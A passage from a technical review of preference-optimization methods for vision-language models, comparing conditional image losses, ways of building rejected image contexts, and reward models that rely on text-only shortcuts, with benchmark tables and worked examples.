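The loss applies only if $p_{\text{multi}}$ is above 0.5 and $p_{\text{single}}$ is below $p_{\text{multi}}$. The first condition excludes pairs that the model ranks wrongly with two images, and the second prevents the loss from weakening a confident single-image preference. Training treats $p_{\text{multi}}$ as a fixed target, so the loss changes only the single-image preference.

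Suppose $p_{\text{multi}} = 0.9$ and $p_{\text{single}} = 0.7$. The gradient of the distillation loss pushes the single-image margin up with a strength of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Ordinary DPO also pushes it up, with a strength of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Distillation therefore gives extra weight to pairs that are clearer with two images. Deng and colleagues weight distillation by 0.3 and single-image DPO by 1.75, so in this example distillation adds about a tenth to DPO's push.

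The measured effect of distillation is also small. On a version of the data with edited images, removing it lowered LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave's average score over five benchmarks from 63.35 to 63.04. Training on two-image prompts alone gave 62.69, so most of what the model learned from them carried over to the benchmarks. Removing the anchors lowered the score much more, to 61.15, which is below mDPO's 62.02 on the same data.

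### The objectives compared on synthetic images

Deng and colleagues also trained two models on SymMPO's data with the second image drawn by an image generator. The scores are averages over the same five benchmarks of hallucination and visual perception:

| Training | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 59.14 | 62.46 |
| DPO | 60.32 | 64.97 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 65.70 |
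| S-VCO | 60.81 | 66.00 |
| SymMPO, without its ordinary DPO loss | 61.50 | 65.88 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 66.26 |

IC-VCO has the best average for both models, but the order of the other methods does not match the theory. Unlike SymMPO, mDPO has a leftover term, yet it scores 0.14 points higher than SymMPO on one model and 0.18 lower on the other. The DPO baseline was trained on both images with their own correct answers, so it appears to use the same row comparisons as SymMPO. If so, SymMPO's lead over DPO comes from the anchors and the margin penalty.

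IC-VCO's lead also depends heavily on one benchmark, BLINK, which accounts for about two-thirds of its advantage over mDPO on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave. Without BLINK, S-VCO and IC-VCO both average 70.6 on LLaVA-OneVision. Several of BLINK's tasks involve more than one image, so training on two-image prompts may have helped IC-VCO directly. IC-VCO also had the advantage of being the only method fine-tuned on two-image prompts before preference training.

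The averages also don't show that IC-VCO lowered LLaVA-OneVision's score on AMBER's questions about relations between objects, from 76.0 to 73.2. DPO raised it to 82.9. mDPO and SymMPO, which also use anchors, scored about 75, while S-VCO, which has no anchor, scored 81.7.

### Does the leftover term matter?

Deng and colleagues could not calculate the leftover term, so they tested its effect indirectly. They compared ordinary DPO with training on the image contrast alone, which scored 1.97 points lower on synthetic data and 0.56 points lower on edited data. The smaller gap on edited data fits their objection, because an edited image stays close to the original, so the two partition functions should be more similar.

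But the two losses differ in more than the leftover term. The image contrast never compares the two answers, and without an anchor its loss can fall while the correct answer becomes less likely. Generated images may also differ in style from the originals, which would let the model distinguish them without using the relevant detail. This difference in style would explain the larger gap on synthetic data equally well.

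A second experiment avoided the difference in images by keeping both images in the prompt and comparing the same answer under two instructions, one naming each image. This brought back a leftover term and lowered the score, but by less than in the first experiment. It still replaced a comparison of answers with a comparison of contexts, so the drop may have the same other causes. A cleaner test would train once with the two columns in separate sigmoids and once with their sum in a single sigmoid. Both would compare the same probabilities, but the leftover term would cancel only in the second. The single sigmoid would still change how the loss weights the pairs, as the 3-point and 1-point example shows.

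Judging by Liu and colleagues' own derivation, the damage seems limited. Let $u$ be the difference in implicit rewards that mDPO uses and $c$ the leftover term. The full loss would weight a pair's gradient by $\sigma(-u-c)$, while mDPO weights it by $\sigma(-u)$. Because $c$ does not depend on the parameters being trained, it changes the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction, acting as a margin that varies from pair to pair. At the start of training in the bench example, the full loss would weight the columns for $a$ and $b$ by 0.73 and 0.27, while mDPO weights both by 0.5.

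Wrong weights can still matter because the pairs compete to change the same parameters. Liu and colleagues argue that equal treatment makes a model attend too much to images with little information and too little to complex ones. Deng and colleagues call the term an uncontrollable offset.

Another, more basic reply is that preferences between responses do not determine how an answer's reward for photograph $A$ compares with its reward for photograph $B$, so many different rewards fit the same data. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO selects the one whose partition function is 1 in every context, which is the implicit reward itself. For that reward the leftover term is $\log 1 = 0$, so the conditional loss is an exact Bradley-Terry loss.

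This reply requires the new assumption that preferences between images follow the implicit reward. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) starts from the related assumption that people choose between two images for the same question and answer according to a Bradley-Terry model. In mDPO, nobody makes such a choice, and the method always treats the cropped image as the worse one.

The assumption is reasonable in the bench example. An implicit reward measures how far an answer's reward is above or below a kind of average over the reference model's answers in the same context. Answer $a$ is above that average for photograph $A$ and below it for photograph $B$, so the conditional loss pushes in the right direction. The assumption can fail when one image is a degraded version of the other. A mediocre description may be below average for a clear photograph, where the reference model has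 better answers, but above average for a crop that makes most of its answers wrong. The ideal model would then give the description a higher implicit reward with the crop, but the conditional loss would push for a higher one with the clear photograph.

The best evidence that the leftover term is tolerable comes from Pair-DPO, the two-column loss that Zhang and colleagues used for their pathology model. They trained one version on this loss alone for 2,000 steps, starting from a model already fine-tuned on the questions. Its paired sensitivity rose from 0.072 to 0.190, and its evidence-weighted accuracy rose from 12.7% to 16.7%, although the accuracy confidence intervals overlap. An image contrast can therefore teach a model to use images even without a DPO loss or an anchor, at least for multiple-choice answers and real slides with opposite findings.

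They also compared objectives on NaturalBench, which pairs everyday photographs for which the same question has different answers. Pair-DPO had the highest sensitivity on all eight models (tied on one) and the best group accuracy on five. Group accuracy counts a set of two questions about two images as correct only if all four answers are correct. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it was 39.8% with Pair-DPO, 41.0% with a loss modelled on S-VCO and 37.6% with one modelled on SymMPO. Only the SymMPO version has no leftover term. Further training on the correct answers without a preference loss gave 38.9%. Each of these figures has a margin of error of about 4 points.

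## How the rejected context is made

The leftover partition term may matter less than the choice of the second context. A conditional loss compares one response in two contexts, so the model can use any difference between them to lower the loss. The contexts should differ in the detail that decides the answer, but they may also differ in the coarse look of an enlarged crop, the style of a generated picture, or a blank patch where an object used to be. If these features appear in every rejected image and in no preferred one, the model can lower the loss just by recognising them.

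Suppose the response names the park, the preferred photograph shows the inscription on the bench, and the rejected photograph is a crop without the inscription. A model could raise the implicit reward of its answers by 1 for intact photographs and lower it by 1 for crops. Every pair would then have a margin of 2, and the conditional loss would fall from 0.693 to 0.127 even if the model never read an inscription. The loss cancels shortcuts that depend only on the response, but this one depends on the image. It would also be useless after training, because people rarely ask about damaged photographs.

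### Crops and random images

Wang and colleagues tried several kinds of rejected image when they trained Bunny with mDPO. On Object HalBench, the share of responses with an invented object was as follows:

| Rejected image | Responses with an invented object |
|---|---|
| Crop of 0–20% (mDPO's default) | 27.0% |
| Crop of 20–50% | 33.7% |
| Variant based on MoCo v2, a method for learning image representations | 32.3% |
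| Random image | 40.7% |
| None (no conditional loss) | 40.3% |

Using random images as the rejected context worked no better than leaving out the conditional loss, probably because an unrelated image is too easy to tell apart from the original, as in the swap tests.

The crop percentages in the mDPO paper are ambiguous. Its default, "randomly cropping less than 20%" of the image, could mean removing or keeping less than a fifth. If the percentage is the share removed, the best rejected image was nearly intact, and the model learned most from a subtle difference. If it is the share kept, the best rejected image was a small fragment, and larger fragments may have done worse because more of the response was still true of them. Without knowing which is meant, we can conclude only that the size of the crop matters.

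Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment*, argue that models trained on corrupted images may simply learn to avoid degraded images. They built a dataset of pairs of real photographs that look alike but differ in a detail, such as a butterfly facing left in one and right in the other. They selected pairs with nearly identical embeddings (similarity above 0.95) in CLIP, an image encoder trained to match images with captions, but clearly different embeddings (below 0.6) in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. GPT-4o then identified the main difference and wrote a question with a separate answer for each image.

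They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,000 of these pairs. With ordinary DPO, 28.3% of its responses on Object HalBench contained an invented object. Adding a comparison with cropped images lowered this only to 26.0%, while their method, JoMPO, lowered it to 12.3%. JoMPO's descriptions covered about as many real objects on AMBER as DPO's (58.9% against 59.0%), so the improvement did not come from mentioning fewer objects.

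However, JoMPO changes the loss as well as the rejected image. It applies DPO to both photographs and also ranks three contexts for each answer: the matching photograph, no photograph and the contradicting photograph. So the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the look-alike photographs.

### Edited photographs

An image generator that works from a text description has to invent everything the description leaves out. The background, lighting and style then change along with the detail in question, and Deng and colleagues argue that a model will learn these broad differences first because they are easier to spot. They therefore edit the original photograph, in four steps:

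1. A vision-language model, QwenVL-Plus, reads the photograph and both responses and writes an editing instruction. If the rejected response contains a specific false detail, the edit makes that detail true. Otherwise, the edit contradicts a detail in the chosen response.
2. The same model rewrites the chosen response to fit the edit, changing as few words as possible. The pipeline records which words changed.
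3. An image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, carries out the instruction. The pipeline pads the photograph to a square first and removes the padding afterwards, which keeps the unedited regions aligned with the original.
4. QwenVL-Plus checks the new image, corrects small errors in the text and discards failed edits.

In the bench example, the rejected response cites an inscription that doesn't exist. The pipeline would add the inscription to the bench and rewrite the honest answer to give the name. Each answer would then be right for only one of the two photographs.

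The pipeline produced 19,453 usable pairs from SymMPO's 21,400 examples. The average CLIP similarity between the two images in a pair was 94.72 out of 100, compared with 72.88 for the synthetic images, which confirms that editing preserves the scene. These scores can't rule out faint traces of editing because CLIP similarity doesn't capture some fine differences, which is why Kim and Yoon needed a second encoder.

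The edited data improved the average benchmark score of every objective on both models. The table includes V-DPO, an earlier method that builds visual guidance into DPO:

| Training | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, edited data | Gain over synthetic data | LLaVA-OneVision, edited data | Gain over synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.40 | +0.08 | 66.08 | +1.11 |
| mDPO | 62.02 | +0.38 | 66.24 | +0.54 |
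| V-DPO | 60.38 | +0.23 | 66.31 | +1.23 |
| S-VCO | 61.41 | +0.60 | 66.34 | +0.34 |
| SymMPO | 62.11 | +0.61 | 66.13 | +0.25 |
| IC-VCO | 63.35 | +0.52 | 66.82 | +0.56 |

Good data do not always make the conditional loss unnecessary. Switching from synthetic images to edited data narrowed the gap between DPO and mDPO from 0.73 to 0.16 points on LLaVA-OneVision, but widened it from 1.32 to 1.62 points on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave.

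The shortcut explanation also doesn't account for DPO's gain of 1.11 points on LLaVA-OneVision. DPO never compares two images for one response, so the model has no rejected image to recognise, and something else about the edited data must have helped. The two responses now differ in only a few words, and Deng and colleagues had every method score only those words when it compared responses to a single image. Without this restriction, IC-VCO scored 63.10 on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, so about half of its gain there came from the text. mDPO may not have used the edited photographs as rejected images at all, because it normally makes its own crops, and Deng and colleagues split each pair into two separate examples for methods without a symmetrical loss.

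The kind of edit also matters. Most edits changed an object's attributes or whether an object was present, and only 828 changed a relation between objects. On AMBER's questions about whether an object is present, all six methods did better with edited data than with synthetic data, on both models. On AMBER's questions about relations, all six did worse with edited data on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, where IC-VCO fell from 75.6 to 70.5. Deng and colleagues suggest that the shortage of relation edits may partly explain IC-VCO's mixed results on relations.

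### Images that provoke a hallucination

*HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses masks for a different purpose, to find out what a model invents when the evidence is gone. It runs an object detector on an image, masks an object the detector finds, such as a sink in a bathroom, and repeats both steps until the detector no longer finds the sink. A vision-language model then describes the masked image ten times. If at least five descriptions still mention a sink, the image counts as a *hallucination-inducing image* for that model.

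HII-DPO itself uses this masked image as the shared context of an ordinary preference pair, not as a rejected context. The model writes two continuations of the same description, one accurate and one that mentions an object the detector cannot find. Because both continuations have the same image as context, recognising the mask does not reveal which one is better. A model could still use a response-only shortcut and lower the loss by mentioning sinks less often whenever it describes a bathroom.

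Yang and colleagues also tested the masked images as rejected contexts. They added them to the training data of SENTINEL, an earlier method that compares accurate and hallucinated sentences, with the unmasked originals as the preferred images. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B include their own benchmark, MOH, which consists of about 800 masked images. (Lower is better in the first two columns.)

| Training | Object HalBench, responses with an invented object | MOH, descriptions that mention the masked object | VQAv2 | TextVQA | ScienceQA |
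|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 52.7% | 68.6% | 78.5 | 58.2 | 66.8 |
| HII-DPO (masked image shared) | 4.0% | 18.8% | 77.8 | 58.2 | 68.6 |
| SENTINEL | 5.5% | 38.8% | 78.4 | 58.2 | 69.2 |
| SENTINEL with masked images as rejected contexts | 1.5% | 8.6% | 77.0 | 57.5 | 67.9 |

Using the masked images as rejected contexts reduced hallucinations further but lowered all three scores for general question answering. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the comparison itself. For example, a description of a bathroom may mention a mirror, a towel and a sink. Masking the sink leaves the mirror and towel visible, but the loss makes the whole description less likely given the masked image. They argue that this teaches the model to say less and weakens useful background knowledge.

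The mask could be a shortcut, because it appears only in the rejected images. Some of the improvement on MOH could therefore come from the model being more cautious when an image contains a mask. That would not explain the drop from 5.5% to 1.5% on Object HalBench, which uses ordinary photographs. More cautious descriptions might explain the drop, but the comparison does not show how many real objects the descriptions mention.

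### Pair-DPO: two real slides with opposite findings

Pathology slides are hard to edit convincingly because a finding such as necrosis or tumour grade is a pattern in the tissue rather than an object to erase. Zhang and colleagues instead trained on pairs of real slides with opposite findings, such as necrosis present in one and absent in the other. They drew these pairs from the archive behind CleanSlide and use the same kind of counterfactual pair for testing. Both slides in a pair come from the same hospital, so a model can't tell them apart by the hospital's staining style.

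With $y_A$ as the correct answer for slide $x_A$ and $y_B$ as the correct answer for slide $x_B$, and the question left out of the notation, the Pair-DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x_A,y_A) - \hat r(x_B,y_A)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x_B,y_B) - \hat r(x_A,y_B)\big)$$

This is the two-column comparison with separate sigmoids, so a general preference for one answer cancels out. Anything the model learns about the cancer type or the hospital also cancels out, because the two slides share them. Each slide is the preferred context in one term and the rejected context in the other, which counteracts shortcuts in the image.

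However, the pairs control only for what the two slides share. Necrosis is more common in aggressive tumours, so a model could learn to answer "present" when it recognises other signs of an aggressive tumour. This would lower the loss, and in a paired test the model would even appear to respond correctly to the evidence.

In training Zhang and colleagues' final model, PairSlide, about 26% of steps use a pair and the rest use ordinary questions. The loss on a pair is the usual loss for answering both questions correctly plus five times the pair loss. They chose the weight of five by comparing settings on validation data. Among the settings whose accuracy was not significantly below that of training without the pair loss, they took the one with the highest paired sensitivity, which measures how much the model's answer probabilities change between the two slides.

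A further experiment compared kinds of rejected slide. Every run started from the same fine-tuned model and lasted 2,000 steps. In the mDPO-style pairs, the rejected slide was a copy of the original with the tiles relevant to pathology removed.

| Training | Evidence-weighted accuracy | Directional accuracy | Paired sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.70% | 59.1% | 0.072 |
| Ordinary questions and answers only | 12.55% | 60.5% | 0.084 |
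| Mixture with mDPO-style pairs | 13.94% | 60.7% | 0.090 |
| Mixture with Pair-DPO | 15.29% | 65.5% | 0.108 |
| mDPO-style pairs only | 13.88% | 57.7% | 0.067 |
| Pair-DPO only | 16.69% | 64.8% | 0.190 |

In the last two rows, the model trained on pairs alone, which gave it about four times as many pair updates as the mixture does. With real slides, the extra updates raised sensitivity from 0.108 to 0.190. With damaged slides, sensitivity was 0.067, lower than before training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to recognise the missing tiles instead of comparing the tissue.

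The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The confidence intervals for 0.067 and 0.072 overlap, so it is safer to conclude that training on damaged slides did not help than that it did harm. No experiment tested whether the model could detect the missing tiles. The damaged slides also have no finding of their own to report, so there is no second answer for which they would be the better context. Real slides do have such an answer, and some of Pair-DPO's advantage may come from using each slide as the preferred context for one answer and the rejected context for another.

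The differences in evidence-weighted accuracy are less certain than those in sensitivity, because the confidence intervals of all six runs overlap.

### The same loss on everyday photographs

To see whether the loss works outside pathology, Zhang and colleagues trained eight general-purpose models on 1,886 pairs from NaturalBench. They gave each model 1,000 steps of ordinary training on the questions, then 800 more steps with one of several objectives. They tested the models on 1,182 pairs whose photographs did not appear in training.

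One of the alternatives searches for a similar photograph to use as the rejected image, as the earlier method Re-Align does. The answer may still be correct for that photograph. If the question is whether a dog is on the sofa, the similar photograph may also show a dog on a sofa, and the loss then makes a correct answer less likely.

| Model | Group accuracy before training | Questions only | Retrieved image | Pair-DPO | Sensitivity, questions only | Sensitivity, retrieved image | Sensitivity, Pair-DPO |
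|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.3% | 38.9% | 37.4% | 39.8% | 1.184 | 1.161 | 1.277 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 28.7% | 37.6% | 33.2% | 37.8% | 1.176 | 1.131 | 1.247 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 31.1% | 37.4% | 34.7% | 37.4% | 1.135 | 1.066 | 1.241 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.3% | 32.4% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 1.074 | 1.095 | 1.222 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 24.6% | 32.9% | 31.3% | 34.3% | 1.053 | 1.019 | 1.115 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 18.5% | 23.5% | 20.9% | 25.6% | 0.820 | 0.818 | 0.918 |
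| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8.4% | 18.4% | 19.3% | 21.0% | 0.728 | 0.694 | 0.908 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 14.5% | 24.1% | 23.3% | 28.4% | 0.895 | 0.824 | 1.062 |

Most of the improvement in group accuracy came from training on the questions, which added 5 to 10 points. Pair-DPO added another 0.06 to 4.28 points, with the largest gains on the two LLaVA models. It raised sensitivity more consistently, by 6% to 25% over training on the questions alone. The models' answer probabilities therefore changed more between the two photographs, but seldom enough to correct a wrong answer.

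Training with retrieved images as the rejected context gave lower group accuracy than training on the questions alone for seven of the eight models. For Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3.5-8B, it also left sensitivity lower than before training. Each retrieved-image result comes from a single run, whereas the figures for Pair-DPO and for training on the questions alone pool three runs. Even so, the pattern across models suggests that a realistic rejected image is not enough if the answer may also be correct for that image.

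### What a good rejected context needs and what it costs

The response has to be wrong for the rejected context, or at least clearly worse than it is for the chosen one. Confirming this requires checking the response against both contexts, which cropping and retrieval skip. This requirement is harder to meet with long responses, because changing one detail leaves most of a long description true. One way to avoid penalising the parts that are still true is to score only the words that depend on the altered detail, as Deng and colleagues do for single images.

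Nothing else about the context should reveal that it is the rejected one. Keeping the two contexts similar helps, but even a faint trace is a reliable cue if it appears only in rejected contexts. A stronger safeguard is to use each context as the chosen one in one pair and the rejected one in another, which requires a correct answer for each context. If only one answer is available, a developer could damage both images equally. In the bench example, both images would be cropped, but only the rejected crop would cut off the inscription.

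The constructions that meet these conditions cost more:

| Construction | Does the answer change? | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Crop or random image | Not checked | Almost nothing |
| Retrieved similar image | Not checked | A search through an image collection |
| Masked object | Checked for the masked object only | An object detector and, for hallucination-inducing images, ten descriptions of each candidate by the model in training |
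| Edited photograph | Checked by a vision-language model | Three calls to that model and about 14 seconds of editing on one H20 GPU |
| Real counterfactual pair | Known from reports or human checks | A labelled archive, or people to verify the questions |

At 14 seconds per image, editing all 21,400 of SymMPO's examples would take about 83 hours on one GPU, which is manageable for most laboratories. Real pairs need no image generation, but they depend on records that few fields keep. Zhang and colleagues could match slides only because the archive links each one to a pathology report, a patient and a hospital. The number of available pairs also limited sensitivity. Training on a tenth of the pairs raised sensitivity above that of training on questions alone, and it was still rising when they had used them all.

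## Reward models for images that score the text alone

Most reward models for images train on ordinary preference pairs, which contain two responses to one image, so their training data includes no rejected images. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li and colleagues measured how much such models learn from the text alone. They trained three reward models from InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, using a different dataset for each: VLFeedback (79,258 instructions), POVID (16,336) and RLHF-V (5,265). They then tested each model on held-out pairs from all three datasets.

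### Accuracy without the images

The first tests stayed within a dataset. Li and colleagues removed the images from training, from testing, or from both:

| Training | Testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% | |
| No images | No images | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% | 1.2 points |
| No images | With images | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% | 1.4 points |
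| With images | No images | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% | 2.8 points |

A model that never received an image lost only 1.2 points, which shows that the text in these datasets is enough to predict most of the labels. The 2.8-point drop is more informative about the ordinary reward model, which was trained with images and kept about 97% of its accuracy without them. On VLFeedback, it did worse without images than the model trained without them (82.5% against 85.4%), so either it had learned to use the images a little or the missing input disrupted its scoring.

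POVID and RLHF-V have only 400 test instructions each. At 87% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3 points, so most of the individual differences on RLHF-V are too small to interpret.

### Accuracy on other datasets

The same reward models, with images, did much worse on data from another source:

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
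| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Average accuracy was 91.4% within datasets and 68.1% across them. The model trained on POVID ranked every POVID test pair correctly but did no better than chance on RLHF-V.

Li and colleagues argue that the amount of training data does not explain why VLFeedback transfers best. A model trained on only 3,000 of its instructions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for one trained on all its instructions. But the smaller training set may still have had more pairs than either of the other datasets. Each VLFeedback instruction has four responses, which can form six pairs, so 3,000 instructions can supply 18,000 pairs, while POVID has about 16,000 in total and RLHF-V about 5,000.

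Some of the drop between datasets could come from different standards rather than shortcuts. The analysis assumes that all three datasets reward the same thing, faithful and helpful responses, but GPT-4V rated the responses in VLFeedback and people corrected them in RLHF-V.

### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

To connect the drop to text, Li and colleagues trained a text-only reward model on the same dataset as the ordinary reward model. They then used the text-only model to split the test pairs from another dataset into those it ranked correctly and those it ranked incorrectly. *Shortcut-Failure Degradation* (SFD) is the ordinary reward model's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second.

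Suppose the text-only model gets 65 of 100 pairs right. If the ordinary model gets 52 of those 65 right and 14 of the other 35, its accuracies on the two groups are 80% and 40%, and the SFD is 40 points. A model whose errors were unrelated to the text-only model's errors would have an SFD of zero.

Across the six combinations of training and test data, SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. When the text alone favored the wrong response, the ordinary model usually scored that response higher, even though it also had the image.

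Wrong labels can raise SFD too, because both models will disagree with them. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random and the text-only model picks the truly better response 70% of the time, a perfect reward model would agree with 95.5% of the labels in the first group and 79.4% in the second, for an SFD of 16. Label noise alone could therefore explain the lowest measured value, but not the average of 39.5, which would require more than 40% of the labels to be wrong.

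The two models also start from the same weights, and the same pairs may be hard for both. Comparing the ordinary model with another model trained on images would give a baseline for how much agreement to expect.

### Where the cues come from

Length explains some of the pattern, because chosen responses tend to be longer in RLHF-V and shorter in POVID. A model that learned from POVID to prefer short responses would be right on only about a third of RLHF-V's pairs, which fits the POVID-trained model's poor score of 47.8%. But a model that learned from RLHF-V to prefer long responses should do just as badly on POVID, and the model trained on RLHF-V scored 75.0% there. As in the length-balanced tests, other cues must matter more than length.

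In POVID, one such cue is the unrequested detail that comes with the injected errors. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a different cue in MM-RLHF, a dataset in which people ranked responses from a fixed set of models. The better models won more often, so a reward model can use their style to predict the label.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* shows how strongly an author's style can affect a reward model. The researchers trained a small scoring layer on top of a fixed vision-language model to prefer human captions to the model's own captions for the same images. The resulting reward model scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, a general test of reward models on which guessing scores 50%.

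Changing one fact in a human caption, for instance turning a red fence blue, worked much better. This keeps the author and style the same, and in two-thirds of the pairs it keeps the length exactly the same. With equal numbers of pairs, training the scoring layer on these edits gave results 3 to 5 points better than training it on RLAIF-V, a curated preference dataset. POVID's problem is therefore probably everything else that changes along with the error, rather than the error injection itself. A text-only model could still detect some one-word edits, though, because a result such as a purple banana is unlikely.

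Benchmarks also contain shortcuts. On the safety and bias questions of Multimodal RewardBench, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8%, while an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the same recipe scored 18.7%. The researchers attribute both scores to length, because the relationship between length and reward had the opposite sign in the larger model.

### Reweighting with a text-only twin

Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can clean every such cue out of a dataset, so their remedy leaves the data alone and changes how much each pair counts. It works as follows:

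1. Start two reward models from the same weights. The main one receives the image, the question and the response. Its twin receives only the question and the response.
2. Compute the usual preference loss of both models on each pair, $L$ for the main model and $L_t$ for the twin.
3. Calculate the *Shortcut-Failure Coefficient*, the twin's share of the combined loss:

$$\text{SFC} = \frac{L_t}{L + L_t}$$

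4. Multiply the main model's loss on that pair by the coefficient. Training treats the coefficient as a fixed number, so the main model can't lower its loss by changing the weight.
5. Discard the twin after training. The main model then costs no more to run than an ordinary reward model.

Take the park bench again. The twin can't see that the photograph shows no name, so it scores the invented name 2 points above the honest answer. Its loss is $-\ln \sigma(-2) \approx 2.127$. The main model uses the photograph and scores the honest answer 1 point ahead, for a loss of $-\ln \sigma(1) \approx 0.313$. The coefficient is

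$$\frac{2.127}{0.313 + 2.127} \approx 0.87$$

Now take a pair in which the rejected response rambles about details that the question did not ask for. The twin recognises the pattern and ranks the pair correctly by 3 points, for a loss of 0.049. If the main model is again ahead by 1 point, the coefficient is

$$\frac{0.049}{0.313 + 0.049} \approx 0.13$$

Ordinary training would give both pairs equal weight because the main model's loss is the same on each. With the coefficient, training gives the bench pair about six and a half times more weight.

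The method depends on the two models coming to score pairs differently. At the start they score pairs almost alike, so every coefficient is close to 0.5 and the reweighting has almost no effect. Once the image helps the main model with some pairs, the method gives those pairs more weight. If the main model follows a shortcut exactly as its twin does, the coefficient stays at 0.5 even on pairs where the shortcut fails. The method can therefore amplify a small use of the image, but it can do little if the main model doesn't use the image at all.

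### Results across datasets and in selection

Reweighting raised average accuracy across datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it within datasets from 91.4% to 90.2%. SFD fell in all six combinations. Smaller versions of the model gained less across datasets, 6.4 points with 2 billion parameters and 6.8 with 4 billion.

These gains are also the best evidence that shortcuts caused much of the original drop. Both runs used the same training pairs and labels, so differences in standards between the datasets can't explain the improvement. But the coefficient reduces the weight of many easy pairs, which might help whether or not text made them easy. A version that reduced the weight of easy pairs without using a text-only twin would separate the two effects.

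Li and colleagues then had InternVL2-8B generate 64 responses to each question, selected the one each reward model scored highest, and had GPT-4o grade it. The benchmarks were MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench, which test general visual abilities, and MMHal-V, a version of the MMHalBench hallucination test in which the grader is also given the image.

| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
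| None (no selection) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, ordinary | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, ordinary | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, ordinary | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

In three of the nine cases, choosing the best of 64 responses with an ordinary reward model scored lower than making no selection. The clearest case was the RLHF-V model on MM-Vet, which scored 39.9 against 43.4. Reweighting improved all nine scores and brought those three above the baseline. Some of the gains are tiny, such as the one from 3.70 to 3.74 on MMHal-V, which is about 4 points out of a possible 576.

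The grader, GPT-4o, is also a concern because it has some of the same bias. When Zou and colleagues used it to judge pairs of answers, its choices matched people's on 85.3% of the pairs where people preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% of the pairs where they preferred the less informative one. Judging pairs is different from grading single answers, but an improvement in GPT-4o's grades is still weaker evidence of image use than the accuracy gains across datasets.

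### Wrong labels and useful text

A text-only model fails both on pairs that need the image and on pairs with a wrong label, so a method that emphasises the model's failures risks emphasising mislabelled pairs.

The coefficient offers some protection against wrong labels, because it also depends on the main model. Suppose an annotator marked the wrong response as better, and both models score it 2 points below the other response. The coefficient is then 0.5, no higher than for an easy pair on which the two models agree. If the image gives the main model more evidence against the label, so that its margin is −3 and the twin's is −1, the coefficient drops to 0.30. If the margins are reversed, the coefficient is 0.70 and the wrong label gets extra weight. Wrong labels also get extra weight if the main model starts to memorise them, although Li and colleagues reduce this risk by training for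 only one pass over the data.

Open preference datasets seem to have many bad labels. Zhang and colleagues started with 470,000 pairs of their own and added about as many from five public datasets, including the three that Li and colleagues used or close relatives of them. Adding the public data lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 74.2% on Multimodal RewardBench and from 79.1% to 77.9% on VL-RewardBench. Accuracy rose on a third benchmark, built by the team that made one of the added datasets. After Zhang and colleagues cleaned the public data, accuracy reached 83.5% on VL-RewardBench and returned to 79.3% on Multimodal RewardBench.

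Their cleaning method does nearly the opposite of the reweighting. Several reward models vote on each pair. Among the pairs where the vote contradicts the label, the procedure reverses the labels of the half with the strongest disagreement. It then keeps the pairs whose labels agree with their own reward model and has several vision-language models vote on the rest. If the voters share a shortcut, this could wrongly reverse exactly the labels that would have taught a model to use the image, such as the label for the honest bench answer. Distinguishing such a pair from a real labeling mistake requires checking the image.

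Preference pairs that can be judged from the text alone are still useful. *BaseReward* (2025) found that preference data without images improved reward models for images. *MSRL* (2026) relies on the same effect, using large-scale reinforcement learning on text preferences before a smaller stage with images. Much of what makes a response clear, relevant or harmless is visible in the text. Reweighting can't distinguish these qualities from a quirk of one dataset, so it gives less weight to both.

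### Newer judges and reward models

Work from 2026 supports the finding about preference data, but not the stronger claim that reward models for images ignore the image.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between datasets. When trained on 50,000 pairs from MM-RLHF, their reward model scored 94.7% on MM-RLHF's own benchmark, which has only 170 pairs, and 51.2% on VL-RewardBench, barely above chance. When trained on 50,000 of their own pairs, whose two responses usually come from the same model, it scored 77.1% and 75.9%, respectively. All these runs included the images, so they show poor transfer but not that text caused it.

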